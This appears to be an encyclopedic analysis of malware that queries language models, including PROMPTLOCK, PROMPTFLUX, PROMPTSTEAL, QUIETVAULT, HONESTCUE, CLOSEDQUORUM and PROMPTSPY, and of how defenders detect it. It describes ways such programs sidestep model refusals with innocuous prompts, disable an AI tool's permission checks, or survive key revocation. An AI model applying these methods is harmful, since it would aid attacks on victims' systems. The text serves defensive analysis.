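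A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers price a model's work. Raz and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $0.70 at the price of GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model, and almost nothing with a small open-weight model. The GPT-5 figure is only a comparison, because they did not test that model and expected commercial providers to block such use. It also excludes the costs of breaking in and negotiating a ransom.

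The team monitored one run on the company server more closely. The larger model found and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, with little disk activity and less than 30 kilobytes of network traffic per second. Raz and colleagues conclude that such an attack could evade tools that look for the heavy disk use typical of ransomware. However, any program that encrypted only nine files would cause little disk activity, with or without a language model.

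Raz and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on a computer that can reach the model, so their experiments skip the hardest part of many real attacks. They acknowledge that the prototype cannot survive a restart, gain higher privileges or spread to other machines, and that it lacks advanced methods of evading security software. They did not compare it with ordinary ransomware on the same computers. The results show that a model can run the middle stages of a ransomware attack in a laboratory, but not that it does so better than code written in advance.

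### An academic prototype in a table of threats

GTIG published its report two months after ESET's correction. It listed PROMPTLOCK in a table of malware it had "detected in 2025", under the heading "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities". GTIG described the program there as "identified as a proof of concept" without saying who identified or made it. The report's text does not mention PROMPTLOCK, ESET or NYU, and its link for the program leads only to a sample on VirusTotal. GTIG does credit CERT-UA with reporting PROMPTSTEAL under another name.

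The row is accurate, since the files did exist and GTIG may well have detected them, but a reader would naturally assume that an attacker had made them. GTIG says that experimental programs give an early sign of how threats are evolving. This is reasonable for PROMPTFLUX, which someone apparently meant to use. PROMPTLOCK, however, shows what a group of academics thought criminals might do, so it should not count as evidence of actual criminal activity. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is clearer because it names the university and says the prototype has caused no actual harm.

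NYU's engineering school cited Google's report to support its own work. In a summary of the Help Net Security article, the school wrote that the report "highlights" the NYU prototype and confirms that attackers are now creating similar malware. GTIG found attackers using malware that queries models, but neither PROMPTSTEAL nor QUIETVAULT is ransomware, and neither uses a model to plan an attack from start to finish.

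### Was it right to build PROMPTLOCK and upload it?

The case for building it is that defenders could prepare for this kind of attack before criminals tried it. Raz told CyberScoop that his team saw ransomware getting worse while AI was getting much better, and wanted to know whether the two could be combined. The paper recommends defences such as monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files that raise an alarm and restricting connections to AI services. The team withheld many of its scripts and model requests so that attackers could not use them.

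Events have partly proved the team right. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* cited a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in the same month as ESET's discovery. A criminal had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations, steal data and write ransom notes. In July 2026, ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* described what may be the first ransomware attack in which a model carried out every stage. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*, the security company Sysdig documented the attack, which damaged a production database. JADEPUFFER's model also broke in and moved between systems, which the NYU prototype could not do.

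The upload is harder to defend. According to iTnews, the team had not clearly marked the files as academic work. Security companies search VirusTotal for new threats, as Cherepanov does, so the team could have expected someone to find the ransomware and take it seriously. A public note beside the files, or a message to the main antivirus companies, would have prevented most of the confusion. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the alarm got people talking about defences. The team does not claim to have planned that benefit, which came from the misunderstanding.

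The upload also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the team released "no usable ransomware samples". The statement may be true only because of the word "usable", since NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program will not work outside a laboratory. Even so, ESET extracted the prompts from the files, and anyone else who obtained a copy could have done the same. The paper's ethics section does not mention the upload.

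## Does querying a language model make malware harder to stop?

The NYU team did not compare its prototype with ordinary ransomware, so its experiments do not show whether querying a model helps malware get past defences. GTIG argues that querying a model does help, because when the model writes code only after the program starts, the file contains less for a static signature to match. GTIG says such programs create functions on demand "rather than hard-coding them into the malware" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2025, *AI Autopsy*, Assured Intelligence).

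This argument applies to scanning files, but many security products also monitor what a program does while it runs. Copying a folder of documents looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the command. Critics add that depending on a model gives malware new weaknesses. Dan Goodin argued in Ars Technica in November 2025 that all five programs were easy to detect, even for products that rely on static signatures. The article's headline also said that the programs failed to work, which is wrong about QUIETVAULT, since it stole over 2,000 secrets, though mostly without AI.

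### Can a provider cut the malware off?

David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that malware is more likely to fail if it depends on an outside company's API. He said Google had already disabled the programs' API keys, so new infections would not work.

Cancelling a Gemini key could have stopped PROMPTFLUX at most. PROMPTSTEAL carried hundreds of keys for Hugging Face, and PROMPTLOCK's model ran on a server that the attacker would control, so Sancho was wrong to think that all the samples called Gemini. QUIETVAULT used its victims' AI tools and had no key of its own to cancel, so a provider could only have blocked the requests or suspended the victims' accounts.

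Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that ESET discovered, starts with a Gemini key in its code, but that the attackers can send it a new one from their command-and-control server. Cancelling a key therefore stops the AI functions only until the attackers replace it.

PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to operate the phone. It sends the model a description of the screen and a goal, and the model returns instructions for where to tap or swipe. The goal described in early reports was to pin the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. GTIG found that the program can accept other goals. Operating the phone is a better use of a model than PROMPTSTEAL's, because screen layouts differ between phones and a program with fixed instructions would often tap in the wrong place.

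PROMPTSPY has to get replacement keys from a command-and-control server, and defenders can look for that server as they would with any other malware. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it on Google Play, and GTIG names no victims.

Attackers can also buy stolen access to AI services. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that GTIG found prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. The increase makes cancelled keys more expensive to replace, but also suggests that criminals value the access.

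### Searching files for keys and prompts

A program that requests its code from a model usually contains the request in its own file. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used this to hunt for such malware. *LABScon25 Replay*, a conference talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes two kinds of search. One looks for API keys, whose format can show which company issued them. The other looks for text structured like a prompt, then uses a small language model to check whether its purpose is malicious.

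The researchers' search of VirusTotal covered a year and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Developers of legitimate programs also leave keys in their code, so the researchers had to examine the prompts as well to pick out the malicious files.

SentinelLABS discovered MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware to query a model. It asks its user to choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code. According to SentinelLABS, the program calls an address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

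The search shows that researchers can find this kind of malware in a large collection of files, but not that antivirus software would stop it on a victim's computer. MalTerminal may have existed for almost two years before anyone described it publicly. The method also works only if a search can read the keys or prompts, and an attacker could encrypt them or have the program download them later. The newer PROMPTSTEAL samples had obfuscated code, though GTIG does not say whether this hid the prompts.

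Many attackers still leave their keys in the file. The security company Arctic Wolf found that about 8% of the samples in its dataset seemed to query a model at runtime, and about 7% contained a model provider's key. If these are largely the same samples, defenders could find most such malware by searching for keys. Arctic Wolf described most uses of the models as primitive, such as generating names or messages.

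Attackers can make a prompt harder to recognise as malicious, even when defenders can read it. HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described in February 2026, prompts Gemini to write a short program in the C# programming language that downloads a file and runs it. Many legitimate installers do the same, and GTIG thinks nobody would consider the prompt malicious without knowing where it came from. Gemini is therefore unlikely to refuse, and a tool that checks prompts for malicious intent may miss this one.

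HONESTCUE uses a standard part of Microsoft's .NET software to compile the code that the model writes and run it in memory, so a scanner cannot find that code on the disk. Attackers can also run code in memory without a model, so the model is only partly responsible for hiding it. The prompt is fixed, so once analysts have a sample, they can search for that exact text.

GTIG thinks one person or a small group with modest skills made HONESTCUE, and that it was probably still a proof of concept. A single VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different samples, perhaps to test whether antivirus products detected them. GTIG names no victims and has not linked the program to a known group. In one sentence of its May 2026 report, GTIG describes HONESTCUE as querying Gemini for ways to disguise VBScript code, but it seems to have confused the program with PROMPTFLUX.

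### Can defenders spot the calls to a model?

Sancho also pointed out that calls to an AI service can reveal malware. On a network where nobody uses Gemini, a request to its API would be "a distinct signal". Encryption hides what the request contains but usually not which company's service receives it.

Watching for traffic to AI services is less useful where employees use AI every day. QUIETVAULT is especially hard to detect this way because its requests went to services the developers already used. A defender would have to notice that an npm package had started the developer's AI tool, or that someone had switched off the tool's permission checks.

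CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency, goes further by making ordinary AI services part of its control system. Fetterman (2026), a researcher at Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes the program in *The Closed Quorum*. It can ask up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, what to do next. Each model votes, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. It needs no further orders from a person or a server the attackers run.

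Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) also reports Talos's finding that if one of the four models refuses or is unavailable, the others can still reach a decision. DeepSeek's vote decides a tie. If all four fail, the program waits and tries again. Cancelling one key would therefore not be enough to stop it.

CLOSEDQUORUM's models choose from a short list of actions, such as stealing data or making sure the malware survives a restart. The program already contains the functions for stealing data, so a static signature could match them. This makes CLOSEDQUORUM a weak example of GTIG's argument about functions created on demand. An ordinary program could work through the list in a fixed order without querying a model. The sample had no working code for one listed action, "move".

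Fetterman expects refusals, usage limits and badly formatted answers to disrupt the program. Talos advises defenders to look for combinations of behaviour instead of blocking AI services. Many legitimate programs contact one model provider, but few contact several and also read the part of Windows that handles passwords. Contacting four providers keeps CLOSEDQUORUM running if one fails, but also makes it easier to notice.

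CLOSEDQUORUM has no confirmed victims. Talos linked its developer to posts about credit card fraud on criminal forums, but the public version contains placeholder keys, and Talos never saw the whole system run. Analysts have therefore had to infer its resilience from the code.

### Can a model write code that evades antivirus software?

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, made a more basic criticism of PROMPTFLUX. As Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, summarised it for O'Flaherty, the program relies on Gemini to evade antivirus software, but Gemini lacks the knowledge to do so. Gee concluded that PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work".

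Defeating a simple static signature does not require much knowledge of antivirus software. A model only has to change the part of the file that the signature matches, and an ordinary rewrite might do that by chance. Newer models are also much better at writing code than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that PROMPTFLUX used. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool, which is harder than disguising a script.

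Hutchins's criticism still applies to PROMPTFLUX's design. GTIG describes no step in which the program checks whether a new version works or gets past a scanner. As with PROMPTSTEAL, the attackers could instead have used the model on their own computers, where they could have tested each version and kept the key and prompt out of the file. Neither method hides what the malware does when it runs.

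Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK. O'Flaherty's article gives the figure for QUIETVAULT as more than half. The PROMPTLOCK figure may actually be for PROMPTFLUX, because Kraemer says Google described the program as in development and testing, which is how GTIG described PROMPTFLUX.

Neither figure justifies calling the programs "easily detected", since many scanners apparently missed them. But if the lower figure refers to PROMPTLOCK, detection had improved, because Raz said that no major product detected the NYU prototype at first. Antivirus companies can update their scanners to recognise the program that sends the prompts, even if the scanners never examine the code the model returns. The advantage GTIG describes would then be greatest before antivirus companies have a sample, which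 is also when ordinary malware is hardest to detect.

Arctic Wolf found that only 16% of the files it analysed had 40 or more detections when it collected them. This suggests that malware linked to AI is not always easy to detect, but most of the files it analysed did not query a model, and 40 detections is a high threshold. The figure also lacks a comparison with equally new malware that does not use AI.

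### What Unit 42 found on customers' computers

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 AI-linked files for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) and checked whether they had appeared on the computers of Palo Alto's customers. Twelve had, or about 3%, and Palo Alto's software raised an alert for every one. Most of the others were proofs of concept, files that organisations used to test their defences, or ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product. Unit 42 concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection".

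The study has little bearing on the programs in GTIG's report, because its records from customers' computers end in June 2025. The PROMPTSTEAL emails came in July and the Nx attack in August, so the study could not have recorded either. Unit 42 does not say how many of the 405 files are newer than its records. Any newer files would count towards the 97% that it did not find on customers' computers, however widely they spread afterwards.

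Unit 42 also does not describe any of the twelve files as querying a model. Most are versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used a model to write some of the code. Another is a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 included one file only because attackers had delivered it alongside lures that used AI brands. Unit 42 says that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That may be true of these files, but not of PROMPTSTEAL, which queries a model while it runs.

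The search method would also miss malware that rewrites itself. Unit 42 looked for each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Even a small change produces a different hash, so a rewritten copy would not match the one in the collection.

Palo Alto Networks sells the software that detected the twelve files, and the study promotes it, which is a reason for caution about the findings, especially when applying them to organisations with weaker protection. The study still offers some support for monitoring behaviour. The fake recipe app had a valid-looking digital signature that at first helped it pass static checks, but Palo Alto's software flagged other unusual features and then confirmed the threat by running the file in an isolated environment. A similar test could catch malware that queries a model, if the model answers during the test.

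### Malware that queries models beside attacks run by agents

The technique has spread slowly. In TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), Fetterman recalls expecting a boom after LAMEHUG, the first public name for PROMPTSTEAL, but about a year later could find only around nine named families of malware that used AI, including research prototypes. Work on CAIRN, a Talos tool that searches for traces of AI use in malware, turned up about 20 more samples. There may be others that nobody has recognised, but the known number is small compared with the attention the technique has received.

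Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has shifted its emphasis towards AI agents, systems that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps with little human help. In February 2026, GTIG wrote that experimental AI malware had not brought "revolutionary paradigm shifts". It had seen an agent tool advertised to criminals but no evidence of the tool's abilities in real attacks. By May, GTIG had reported that a group with suspected links to China used agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The same report still featured PROMPTSPY prominently, as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks.

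Coverage of GTIG's September report is mostly about AI agents. CyberInsider reports that a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that GTIG also links to poisoned software packages. SecurityWeek's summary of the report does not mention malware that queries a model.

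Google Threat Intelligence Group went further on 16 November 2026, claiming in the title of a report that agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold". The report opens by describing attackers who are moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, announces an "era of autonomous attacks" and promotes a Google security product. Such language calls for the same caution as the announcement of a "new operational phase" a year earlier.

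Outside Google, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that attackers used Cairn, an open-source agent framework unrelated to Talos's tool, to break into real organisations. The three later programs, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM, have no publicly known victims.

Agents also avoid some of the weaknesses critics found in malware that queries a model. An attacker can run an agent on a separate server and use it to control ordinary hacking tools. The victim's computer then does not have to hold an API key or a prompt, and the victim's network does not have to carry calls to a model provider, so the victim's defenders have to rely on detecting the break-in itself. The provider can still close the attacker's account, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model.
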